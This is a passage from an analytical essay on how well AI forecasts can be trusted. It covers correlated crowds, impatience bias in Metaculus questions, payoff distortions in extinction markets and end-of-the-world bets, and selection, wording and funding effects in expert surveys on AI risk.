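σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average is therefore as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters.

| Forecasters | Independent equivalent if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.77 |
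|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,900 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The equivalent number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many people join. At the low end of the human range, the 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus' general AI question would be equivalent to ten independent ones. Spiro's three models are equivalent to about 1.2. (Spiro prints 1.3, the limit for an unlimited number of such models.) The same formula applies to AI models that grade other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine such models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and that all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items.

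Nobody can measure ρ for the date of general AI, because the question hasn't resolved. ρ could easily be above the usual human range, since the forecasters read much of the same research and watch the same model releases. Herding would raise it further. But a high ρ is not a sign of dishonesty, because even a large crowd of sincere forecasters can make the same mistake.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to hide the crowd's forecast at first. Metaculus does this so that the earliest forecasts don't influence later ones too much. For questions about the 2022 mpox outbreak, it revealed the combined forecast after ten people had entered their own, according to *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024). Ten is a sensible number if Dillon's figures are a guide. On questions that eventually attracted 32 to 90 forecasters, the crowd's Brier score improved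 from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight, but only to 0.179 with 32.

Hiding the crowd's forecast for a few days helps much less on an AI question that stays open for ten years, because nearly everyone will answer after the forecast appears. Users can also look up the answer on another site or in the news. Forecasters paid for their own accuracy have reason to dislike the rule, since seeing the crowd's forecast would help them. When Estimize started hiding its consensus, it told users that their estimates might be less accurate than their peers' average but would help to build a better consensus.

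A platform can keep most of the benefit of both arrangements by asking every new user for a private estimate, then showing the crowd's estimates and allowing a revision, as the Estimize pilot did. Publishing separate averages for the first and revised estimates would show readers how much of the agreement existed before people saw one another's numbers. This also works for discussions among experts if they write down their forecasts before anyone speaks. It can't remove the influence of what people have already read, or of an AI model they consulted beforehand. Platforms could at least ask about AI use, and Spiro recommends that they measure and report how diverse their forecasters are.

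Platforms could also stop rewarding copied forecasts. Metaculus' staff have considered a leaderboard based only on each person's last forecast before the community prediction becomes visible, and accuracy measures that leave out forecasts very close to that prediction. The leaderboard would reward independent judgement, though only in the first few days of a question. Leaving out close forecasts is riskier, because someone who honestly agrees with the crowd would have to move away from it to get any credit.

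A market scoring rule avoids that problem by paying each forecaster for how much they improve on the forecast displayed when they arrive. If the display shows q and the forecaster believes p, an honest report improves the expected Brier score by (p − q)². Copying the display earns nothing, and a forecaster who moves it from 30% to an honest 40% expects to gain 0.01. The rule also pays nothing to a researcher who spends a month on a question and concludes that the crowd was right, even though readers would learn something from that conclusion. Few people will do such work unless somebody pays for it separately.

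## Questions about distant or catastrophic events

Forecasters who predict when general AI will arrive may wait decades for a score, and impatience can lead them to give a date that is too early. They can also understate the probability of human extinction, because they would never be rewarded for predicting it correctly.

### Why an early yes is worth more

When a question can resolve early only as yes, an impatient forecaster gains by overstating the chance of the event. Hoga and Lehmann work out by how much in a model with two periods. Let p be the chance the event happens at all, e the chance it happens in the first period, and r the extra weight the forecaster puts on a score in the first period. If r is 0.5, a score in the first period counts 1.5 times as much as the same score in the second. A forecaster who reports G faces three cases: the event happens in the first period, it happens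 in the second, or it doesn't happen.

| Case | Probability | Brier score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens early | e | (1 − G)² | 1 + r |
| Event happens late | p − e | (1 − G)² | 1 |
| Event does not happen | 1 − p | G² | 1 |

The weighted expected score is

(p + er) × (1 − G)² + (1 − p) × G²,

which is lowest, and so best, when

G = (p + er)/(1 + er).

With p = 0.30, e = 0.20 and r = 0.5, the best report is about 36%. The incentive is weak, since reporting 36% instead of 30% improves the weighted score by less than 0.005.

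The bias reverses if a question can resolve early only as no. A question on whether OpenAI will hold first place on a leaderboard all year can resolve as no in February but not as yes until December, so an impatient forecaster reports too low a probability. If a question can resolve early as either yes or no, the bias could go in either direction.

### The evidence from Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this bias in yes-or-no questions on Metaculus up to August 2024. They compared 775 scheduled questions, such as which party would control the US Senate after an election, with 798 unscheduled ones that could resolve early only as yes, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge to Crimea before 2024. They used 215,581 forecasts by 202 people who had each answered at least 40 questions of each kind. When these people said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on scheduled questions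 but only 17.1% of the time on unscheduled ones.

The two sets of questions differ in subject. Elections account for a quarter of the forecasts on scheduled questions and hardly any on unscheduled ones, which are more often about geopolitics, pandemics and technology. Hoga and Lehmann therefore weighted the forecasts so that both sets had a similar mix of topics. They also compared each person's forecasts on scheduled questions with the same person's forecasts on unscheduled ones, in case the two kinds attracted different people. Neither step changed the result much. With both adjustments, their estimates are:

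- scheduled: frequency of the event = −0.051 + 1.067 × forecast
- unscheduled: frequency of the event = −0.041 + 0.938 × forecast

| How often the event happened | Typical forecast, scheduled | Typical forecast, unscheduled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% |

The impossible figure of 100.4% comes from fitting a straight line, which is unreliable near the extremes. The gap is still large in the middle of the range and statistically very clear.

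It is less certain whether impatience causes the gap, partly because the gap seems too big. Suppose people's forecasts on scheduled questions show what they honestly believe. For events that happened half the time, impatience would then explain the gap only if people valued the score from a yes 28% more, on average, than the same score at the deadline. For events that happened 70% of the time, the figure is 59%. Yet the median forecast looked only 118 days ahead, and someone who discounts money at 20% a year would pay only about 6% extra to receive it 118 days sooner. The model also implies that the distortion should disappear as a belief approaches 100%, but the estimated gap keeps growing.

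A rival explanation is that people sincerely expect change too soon. Hoga and Lehmann accept that they can't separate impatience from a mental bias that affects only unscheduled events. They think impatience is more likely because, on a further 197 questions where only a no could come early, forecasts tended to be too low, as they would be if forecasters were impatient. This is evidence against a simple habit of saying yes too often, but much weaker evidence against expecting change too soon, because someone who expects change too soon would overrate the chance of an early knockout as well as an early breakthrough. The pattern was also less clear than in the main sample, and most of these questions were about sporting competitions.

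An experiment could settle the question by paying one randomly chosen group of forecasters as soon as the event happens and another on a fixed date. Until someone runs one, there is good evidence that forecasts on unscheduled questions are too high, but only suggestive evidence that forecasters are deliberately inflating them.

### Dates for AGI

Questions on when AGI will arrive are unscheduled and have very long horizons, so impatience could matter more for them than for any question in the Metaculus sample. Hoga and Lehmann prove that an impatient forecaster who gives a probability for every possible date should shift the whole forecast earlier. If a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, their honest median is ten years away. If they discount future scores at 5% a year, the best median to report is 7.6 years away, and at 10% it is 5.7 years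 away.

Public predictions have the same problem even when they aren't formally scored. Someone who says that AGI will arrive by 2040 could win praise in 2030 if AGI arrives that year, while someone who says that it won't has to wait until 2040 for any credit.

There are several reasons not to push AGI dates back by a standard amount. Only 2% of the forecasts on scheduled questions and 3% of those on unscheduled questions were about AI, and no forecast in the sample covered more than about seven years. Hoga and Lehmann don't expect the size of their estimate to apply in other settings. Forecasters may also care too little about a score due in 2045 to shade their reports for it. In Todd's comparison of recent forecasts with actual AI progress, most groups had expected too little progress, so any bias towards early dates was smaller than the errors in the other direction.

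### When the winners cannot collect

Catastrophe pushes reports the other way. Let s be what a good score is worth to the forecaster if the catastrophe happens, as a fraction of its normal value. For a pandemic that kills one person in ten, s might be fairly high, since most forecasters would survive, though they would have other things on their minds. For extinction it is zero. The forecaster minimises

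ps × (1 − G)² + (1 − p) × G²,

so the best report is

G = ps/(ps + 1 − p).

| Value of a score after the catastrophe (s) | Best report for a belief of 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0% |

A reader can't infer a forecaster's belief from a low reported probability without knowing s. A report of 1% is honest if s is 1, but it implies a belief of 2% if s is 0.5 and about 9% if s is 0.1.

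In November 2025, jzima's Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) stood at 1%, with about 1,700 forecasters. Some of them may have entered a low number because they can earn points only if humans survive. But most adults who answered will be dead by 2100 anyway, so the points are worth almost nothing to them and they have little reason to misreport. On a smaller Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, the median of 70 forecasts in October 2024 was also 1%, but the mean was 13.2%. At least a few people had therefore given high probabilities despite the incentive, which the median does not reflect.

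Forecasts on related questions suggest that Metaculus' direct forecast of extinction may be too low. In a comment on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, the market's creator multiplied five Metaculus forecasts: 50% for an early form of AGI by 2027, 48% for superintelligence within three years of that, 50% for a bad transition, 75% for a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and 40% for extinction after such a collapse. The result is 3.6% for this decade alone, compared with Metaculus' direct forecast of 1.4% for the whole period to 2100. The comparison is rough because the five questions don't fit together exactly and different people answered them. The last two questions also have the payoff problem, so 3.6% could also be too low.

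### Extinction markets

Nobody can collect on a Yes contract that pays out after human extinction. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that this is largely why Polymarket and Kalshi had no such contracts. Manifold has many, and *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* compares their prices from around the start of 2025. An ordinary market on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at 5%.

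A similar market by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky stood at 13%. It is due to be cancelled in 2027, before anyone knows the answer, but traders keep what they have made by buying and selling before then, so they can profit from Yes if the price rises. This gives pessimists a reason to trade, but they are betting on what other traders will think in 2027, and the outcome never corrects the price. The eight-point gap may have nothing to do with the payoff rules, since people who share Yudkowsky's fears may be more likely to find his market.

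Other prices make little sense. Manifold's markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood between 12% and 13%, which implies almost no risk between 2060 and 2150. The creator of the market on extinction from any cause before 2030 noted that it was priced below the market on extinction by AI alone, although the first event includes the second. In an ordinary market, traders would profit by removing such contradictions. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls these markets "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's play money, mana, which seems about right.

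### The cost of waiting

Prices in long-dated markets can be badly wrong even when every trader will live to collect. Suppose a trader believes an event has probability p, and savings earn interest at an annual rate i. A dollar paid in T years is worth d = 1/(1 + i)^T today. Buying Yes and holding it pays better than saving only if the price of Yes is below pd. Buying No and holding it pays better than saving only if the price of Yes is above 1 − (1 − p)d. Between those two prices, the trader does better to save. The table shows this range for a trader who believes the probability is 30%, when savings earn 4% a year.

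| Years until payment | Lowest price that the trader would leave alone | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 33% |
| 5 | 25% | 42% |
| 10 | 20% | 53% |
| 25 | 11% | 74% |

In extinction markets, reluctance to buy Yes pushes its price down, while the long wait for No to pay out pushes the price of Yes up. In December 2026, a trader who thinks extinction before 2030 is impossible, and who can earn 4% elsewhere, should pay no more than about 89 cents for No, so Yes could stay at 11% even if nobody believed in it. For extinction before 2100, No is worth less than 6 cents today, and Yes could stay as high as 94%. On Manifold, traders can instead bet in markets that resolve sooner, and *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* mentions these better returns as a reason why people don't buy No. An extinction price may therefore be too low because Yes can't pay or too high because No pays too slowly, and readers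 can't tell which from the price alone.

### Bets that pay the optimist later

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first, because a pessimist who turns out to be right can still spend the money beforehand. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030.

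The terms of the bet are weak evidence of what Caplan or Yudkowsky believes. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year after inflation, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. If savings earn 2% after inflation, Caplan gains on average as long as the chance of not being repaid, whether because of default, forgetfulness or the end of the world, is under about 35%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not necessarily express a strong view. Yudkowsky had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive.

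*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a later, larger bet, made in 2024. The optimist gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Colbourn, who fears that AI will soon cause extinction, promised to pay back €20,000 plus inflation after the end of 2027 if still alive. The optimist put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, but calculated that the bet was worthwhile even if only 60% of the money came back, so the same terms would also have suited someone who thought extinction had a 30% chance.

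Colbourn's side of the bet is no easier to interpret. Commenters pointed out that an ordinary loan would have been cheaper. Colbourn replied that banks won't lend to someone without a regular income, that the money would do more good at PauseAI now than twice as much would later, and that the main motive was to show how seriously Colbourn took the danger. That last motive is an outside interest, so the bet may exaggerate Colbourn's belief, as a shaded forecast would. Guaranteeing the repayment was also a problem. If the pessimist locks up €20,000 to reassure the optimist, the pessimist has less money to spend before the predicted catastrophe than if there were no bet.

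In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports paying Colbourn $250 for $500 plus inflation at the start of 2030, a return of more than 19% a year. Caplan adds that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. This is true only of people who are nearly certain of doom or can borrow cheaply. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within three years at 10%, and who borrows at 5% above inflation, has a 90% chance of owing $1.16 for each dollar borrowed. The expected cost is $1.04, so even someone this worried loses by borrowing.

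### Fixed payment dates and interest

Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy for impatience is to award every score on one fixed date. For example, a platform asks whether AGI will have arrived by 1 January 2030, rather than when it will arrive, and awards no points before that date, even if the answer is clear in 2028. Forecasters then wait equally long for their points whether the answer is yes or no. Several such questions, with dates such as 2028, 2030 and 2035, together approximate a full forecast of when AGI will arrive.

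The drawback is that everybody waits until the latest possible moment, which makes distant questions even less attractive. A platform also can't postpone the admiration a forecaster gets for correctly predicting an event early. This could be a serious limit, because Hoga and Lehmann found the bias on Metaculus, where most forecasts earn only reputation.

Another remedy is to make rewards grow over time. If an exchange pays 4% interest on stakes and traders can earn 4% elsewhere, the range of prices at which they won't trade shrinks to a single point. To do the same with scores, a platform would have to know how impatient each forecaster is, which varies from person to person. Neither interest nor a fixed date helps with questions about extinction, because forecasters would not be alive to collect a reward of any size.

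### Short-term indicators and conditional questions

Forecasters can instead answer questions about smaller or earlier events that would make a catastrophe more likely. Scrooge McDuck created a series of Manifold markets on whether an AI disaster will kill at least a given number of people before 2029. The idea is that the chance of a war or plague falls with its size in a fairly regular way, called a power law, so prices for smaller AI disasters might indicate the risk of the largest.

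The extrapolation is very sensitive. Suppose a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people has a 10% chance, and the chance of at least N deaths is

10% × (1,000/N)^a.

For eight billion deaths, this gives 0.4% if *a* is 0.2 but 0.004% if *a* is 0.5. A few small disasters could not establish *a* that precisely, and an AI that set out to kill everyone would differ in kind from a software accident. Early market prices did not help either. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* records 55% for at least 1,000 deaths and 56% for at least 10,000, although the second cannot be more likely than the first. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

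Indicators also inherit part of the payoff problem. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* shows that if extinction in effect cancels all bets, a contract's fair price is the chance of the event given that people survive until payment:

price = P(event) × (1 − P(extinction if the event happens))/(1 − P(extinction)).

Suppose a serious loss of control over an AI system has a 20% chance of happening, and a quarter of the time it leads to extinction before payment. If there is no other route to extinction, the total extinction risk is 5%, and a contract on the loss of control should trade at 20% × 0.75/0.95, or about 16%. The discount is much smaller for contracts that pay within months or cover events less closely tied to extinction, which is a good reason to choose indicators that resolve quickly.

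Conditional questions connect an indicator to the catastrophe. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* gave a 66% chance that AI would reduce humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 if an AI catastrophe met with an insufficient response before 2050, and 4% otherwise. A reader who gives such a failure a 20% chance can combine the figures:

0.2 × 66% + 0.8 × 4% = 16.4%.

People will be alive to score the 20% forecast, and the result will show whether to move towards 66% or 4%. But nobody will ever collect on the 66%, so the unscorable part of the forecast has only moved to another question. This market also had just two traders. Methods that score forecasts against other people's forecasts don't need an outcome, but they have their own problems.

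### Separating whether from when

Even a good indicator market may give poor warning of timing. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, studied Polymarket questions about wars and diplomacy with several possible deadlines. On 21 February 2026, a week before the US struck Iran, a bet that it would strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, by 31 March 63 cents, and by 31 December 75 cents. These prices implied a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year and, if one came by then, a 27% chance (20/75) that it would come within the week.

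Fan and colleagues split the logarithmic score in the same way across 338 sets of such contracts. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would. One day before the first public report, the most heavily traded contract was priced at 50% or more for only 56% of the geopolitical events that happened, but for all 51 of the central-bank decisions they used as a comparison.

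Reading all the deadlines together gave more reliable warnings than reading a single contract. If a reader treated any probability of at least 50% as a warning that the event would happen within seven days, 44.5% of the warnings from the full set of deadlines were right, compared with 24.1% from a single contract. But the full set produced fewer warnings and caught only 18.8% of the events, while the single contract caught 43.5%.

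None of this concerned AI, and the estimate for timing is imprecise because the 338 sets came from only 45 stories. An exchange could still list a question about a dangerous AI capability with several deadlines, which would let readers tell "probably, but not soon" from "probably not". The method should work best over weeks or months. When deadlines are years apart, the cost of waiting affects the later contracts more than the earlier ones, so the ratio of their prices would partly reflect that cost as well as beliefs about timing.

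## Conflicts of interest and self-selection in expert surveys

Expert surveys don't pay for accuracy, so they can ask about human extinction without the payout problems that distort markets. But respondents also lose nothing by answering falsely. In the shading model, someone with an outside interest and no scoring penalty would report 0% or 100%. However, one answer hardly affects the result. In a survey with 1,321 answers, a researcher who believes 10% but reports 90% raises the mean by 0.06 percentage points, and nobody can reward an anonymous respondent for doing so. The larger risks come from whom the organisers invite, who replies, how the questions are worded and who funds the survey.

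### Four surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which the team ran for the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 they emailed people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). An academic journal published the results in 2025.

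In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, who tried to change one another's minds. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute also puts new questions each month to LEAP, its large continuing panel.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other experts' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

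| Survey | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Persuasion Tournament | At least 800 million deaths | 2100 | Median 12% (AI experts), 2.1% (superforecasters) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | Median 2% |
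| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable harm to institutions or rights | 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |

The tournament's figures come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which also reports that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. LEAP's 2% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The panel's estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on answers from May and June 2026, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

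### Who is asked

The four surveys cover different events, but this doesn't fully explain why their results differ. LEAP's experts also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 if it happened at all, which implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031. Almost any disaster with enough deaths or financial losses to count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study would also count here, so experts who agreed with LEAP's panel should have given all such catastrophes combined less than 16%. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to one category alone, AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

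Part of this gap comes from the methods. The Delphi study also counted harms such as a global collapse of democracy, assumed that companies and governments would take no new precautions against AI risks, and reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up. The rest probably comes from the choice of experts. Saeri and colleagues asked people to rate only the risks they knew well, and warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

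Saeri and colleagues also recruited experts through a public self-nomination form. Of 826 people invited directly or nominated by colleagues, 163 completed the survey. About 109 other panel members, or 40% of the panel, came through the form or through professional networks. Applicants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than experts in general.

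Responses from an audience at Harvard University show how large the effect of self-selection could be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the extinction question from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the audience was also not a random sample, because its members had chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

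AI researchers can be listed from their publications, but there is no similar list of "AI experts" in the wider sense, so a survey's organiser has to decide how many of each kind to include. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. A panel with twice as many economists would be no less expert, but its median forecast might be quite different.

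One possible way to choose between groups that disagree is to compare their past accuracy. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the tournament's forecasts with what happened. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

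That favours the experts on AI capabilities, but it is weak evidence about catastrophe. Across all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Forecasters' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the record gives little reason to prefer 12% to 2.1%.

Forecasters have done better on some shorter-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close to the result on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tests hacking skills. Superforecasters have also changed their views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, they expected AGI in 2047, slightly sooner than the experts, who expected it in 2050. Both dates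 assume AGI arrives before 2100, which each group gave a median probability of 80%.

### Who answers

If a fraction r of the invited experts reply, then

mean of all experts = r × (mean of those who replied) + (1 − r) × (mean of those who did not).

In the AI Impacts survey, 15% of the researchers invited replied, and they gave a mean extinction risk of 16.2%. Nobody knows the mean for the 85% who did not reply, which would have almost six times as much weight in an average over everyone invited.

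| Assumed mean of the silent 85% | Mean of all the researchers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 19.4% |

Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Even if everyone who did not respond would have given less than 10%, that group would still be at least 6% of the researchers the survey reached.

Grace and colleagues tried to reduce the number of people who didn't respond and make them less different from those who did. Their invitations described the survey vaguely, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to open it. They first offered $50 to one test group and nothing to another, found that far more people replied when paid, and then offered the money to everyone. They also checked for non-response bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

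Earlier surveys compared respondents with non-respondents more directly. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers contacted 2,652 conference authors in 2019 and looked up the backgrounds of those who didn't reply. Respondents were more likely to work at universities and had published less influential research, but the differences did not seem alarming. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers with similar careers can hold very different views on extinction risk.

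*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an early survey whose organisers pressed 28 non-respondents to answer. The three who did so all expected human-level AI sooner than the average respondent. The organisers had feared the opposite, but three answers are very weak evidence. People who reject the premise of a survey are likely to be missing from its results. One conference speaker refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire", complaining that it ignored the failure of all work in AI.

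A follow-up of this kind would be worth repeating with more money. Suppose AI Impacts chose 200 researchers at random from those who had not responded and offered each $300 to reply. If 150 replied, the share of researchers whose views remained unknown would fall from 85% to about 21%, ignoring sampling error. The payments would total $45,000, about a third of the cost of paying $50 to each of the 2,778 original respondents.

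### How the question is worded

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of their questions, so differences between the answers must come from the wording or from chance. They asked some respondents for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or disempowerment, and others for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is narrower, so its probability can't be higher. But the median answer for it was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader event, and the mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. A gap of that size between the means would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and the same pattern had appeared in the 2022 survey.

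Forecasts of dates are even more sensitive to how the question is worded. When the survey asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the answers implied a wait of 17 years. When it asked for the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 or 40 years, the answers implied a wait of 34 years. Combining the two versions gave a date of 2047. A similar question, about when machines could do every occupation, gave 2116.

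The most extreme framing effect that Grace and colleagues mention comes from another study, which asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw the odds of various unlikely events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of close to one million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might give steadier answers, but the difference between 3% and 5% still deserves little weight.

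Organisers can also misread the answers to their questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of the panel would describe progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and its first LEAP report presented the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. But someone who expects experts to disagree about what they have seen might predict that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" without thinking that rapid progress has a 23% chance. Critics pointed this out in November 2025, and according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both the report and the announcement.

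*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) adds that a survey's general theme and the order of its questions can influence people's answers. The Delphi study asked about 24 kinds of harm and no benefits. LEAP covered major risks in one wave and benefits such as longer lives in the next, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. That is better balanced overall, although people answering the risk wave were still thinking mainly about disasters.

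### Coordinated answers

Suppose 100 people answer a survey and ten of them have agreed to give the same high number, x. The published mean is

0.9 × honest mean + 0.1 × x,

so it moves by a tenth of the distance between x and the honest mean. With an honest mean of 16.2%, ten answers of 50% raise it to 19.6%, and ten answers of 100% raise it to 24.6%. The more extreme the lie, the greater its effect.

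The median is much harder to move. If all ten false answers are at the top, the median of all 100 falls between the 50th and 51st of the 90 honest answers, at about their 56th percentile. It stays there whether the ten people write 50% or 100%. In the AI Impacts survey, the 56th percentile lies between 5% and 10%, so the ten would have affected the median no more than the change of wording did.

A median gives less protection against strategic answers when experts fall into two camps. If 48 honest respondents say 1% and 42 say 30%, the median is 1%, but adding ten strategic respondents who answer 30% or higher raises it to 30%. A median can also hide a minority who are sincerely worried. Organisers should therefore publish the mean, the median and the spread of answers together.

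Small panels that report means are the easiest to influence. As few as 34 experts rated some of the Delphi study's risks. One expert in a group that size could raise the mean by 2.6 percentage points by answering 100% instead of 10%, which might push a risk above the 10% threshold in the study's headline finding. There is no evidence that anyone did this, or that respondents to any of the four surveys coordinated their answers.

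### Company employees among the respondents

If AI companies' staff adjust their answers to suit their employers, industry respondents should answer differently from academics. In the AI Impacts survey, both groups gave a median extinction risk of 5%. When asked about the overall effect of AI that can do every task, industry respondents gave a median probability of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics, and both groups gave 5% to an extremely bad one. Region made more difference than employer, since researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median extinction risk of 10%.

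This is decent evidence against a large bias among industry researchers as a whole, but it doesn't rule out bias among the people with the most at stake. "Industry" covers everyone from a founder with billions of dollars in shares to an engineer at a company that only uses AI. Opposite biases could also cancel out in a median if some employees gain from alarm about AI and others gain from calm.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their experts may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They say that keeping answers anonymous and publishing only combined results limits the influence of any one person's interests. Combining answers does dilute one respondent's bias, but not a bias that most respondents share. Anonymity makes a shared bias harder to detect, because readers can't compare the answers of experts who have a stake in AI with those of experts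 who don't.

Many of the experts are also listed as authors on the Delphi paper, which calls for "urgent, concrete action" and recommends regulation. They may well be right, but people who want such action had a reason to join the panel and give high numbers, and the study offers no way to tell how much this affected its results.

### Philanthropies that fund forecasting

Foundations that worry about AI catastrophe raise the opposite suspicion. Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on reducing that risk, paid for the AI Impacts survey. It has also funded the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus. A foundation that benefits from high estimates can influence a survey by choosing which questions and researchers to fund, even if it never alters an answer.

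There are good replies to the stronger forms of this charge. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose a method after seeing which one gave the most alarming number. Most of their questions were identical to those in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute has also published results that count against alarm, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction. It contrasts its experts' estimate of a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 with Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction within the next few decades.

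The highest near-term estimates came from the Delphi study, which had a quite different funder. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis. Four surveys are too few to separate the effect of funders from the surveys' other differences. In these cases, though, how experts were recruited seems to explain more of the variation in estimates than who funded the survey.

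When one foundation pays for much of a field, researchers may share its view of which questions matter even if nobody asks them to. A survey that finds extinction risk negligible could also make further surveys on the subject harder to fund. Nobody seems to have tested whether either effect has changed any published forecast.

Forecasting organisations also have their own interests. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with human ones, and in September 2026 it launched a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI models. The institute also summarised superforecasters' views on how soon AI would beat that benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for those views and that the full report was much more cautious. Good Judgment also has an interest, because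 it sells the work of human superforecasters. Readers could easily check the dispute because the institute had published the full report.

### Disclosure and recusal

Medicine and climate science have dealt with similar conflicts for longer. Medical journals ask authors to list payments and shares connected with their subject. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that on panels writing treatment guidelines, only a minority of members should have conflicts and the chair should have none. The same year, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change adopted a policy that requires its authors to declare their interests and allows the panel to exclude people whose conflicts can't be resolved.

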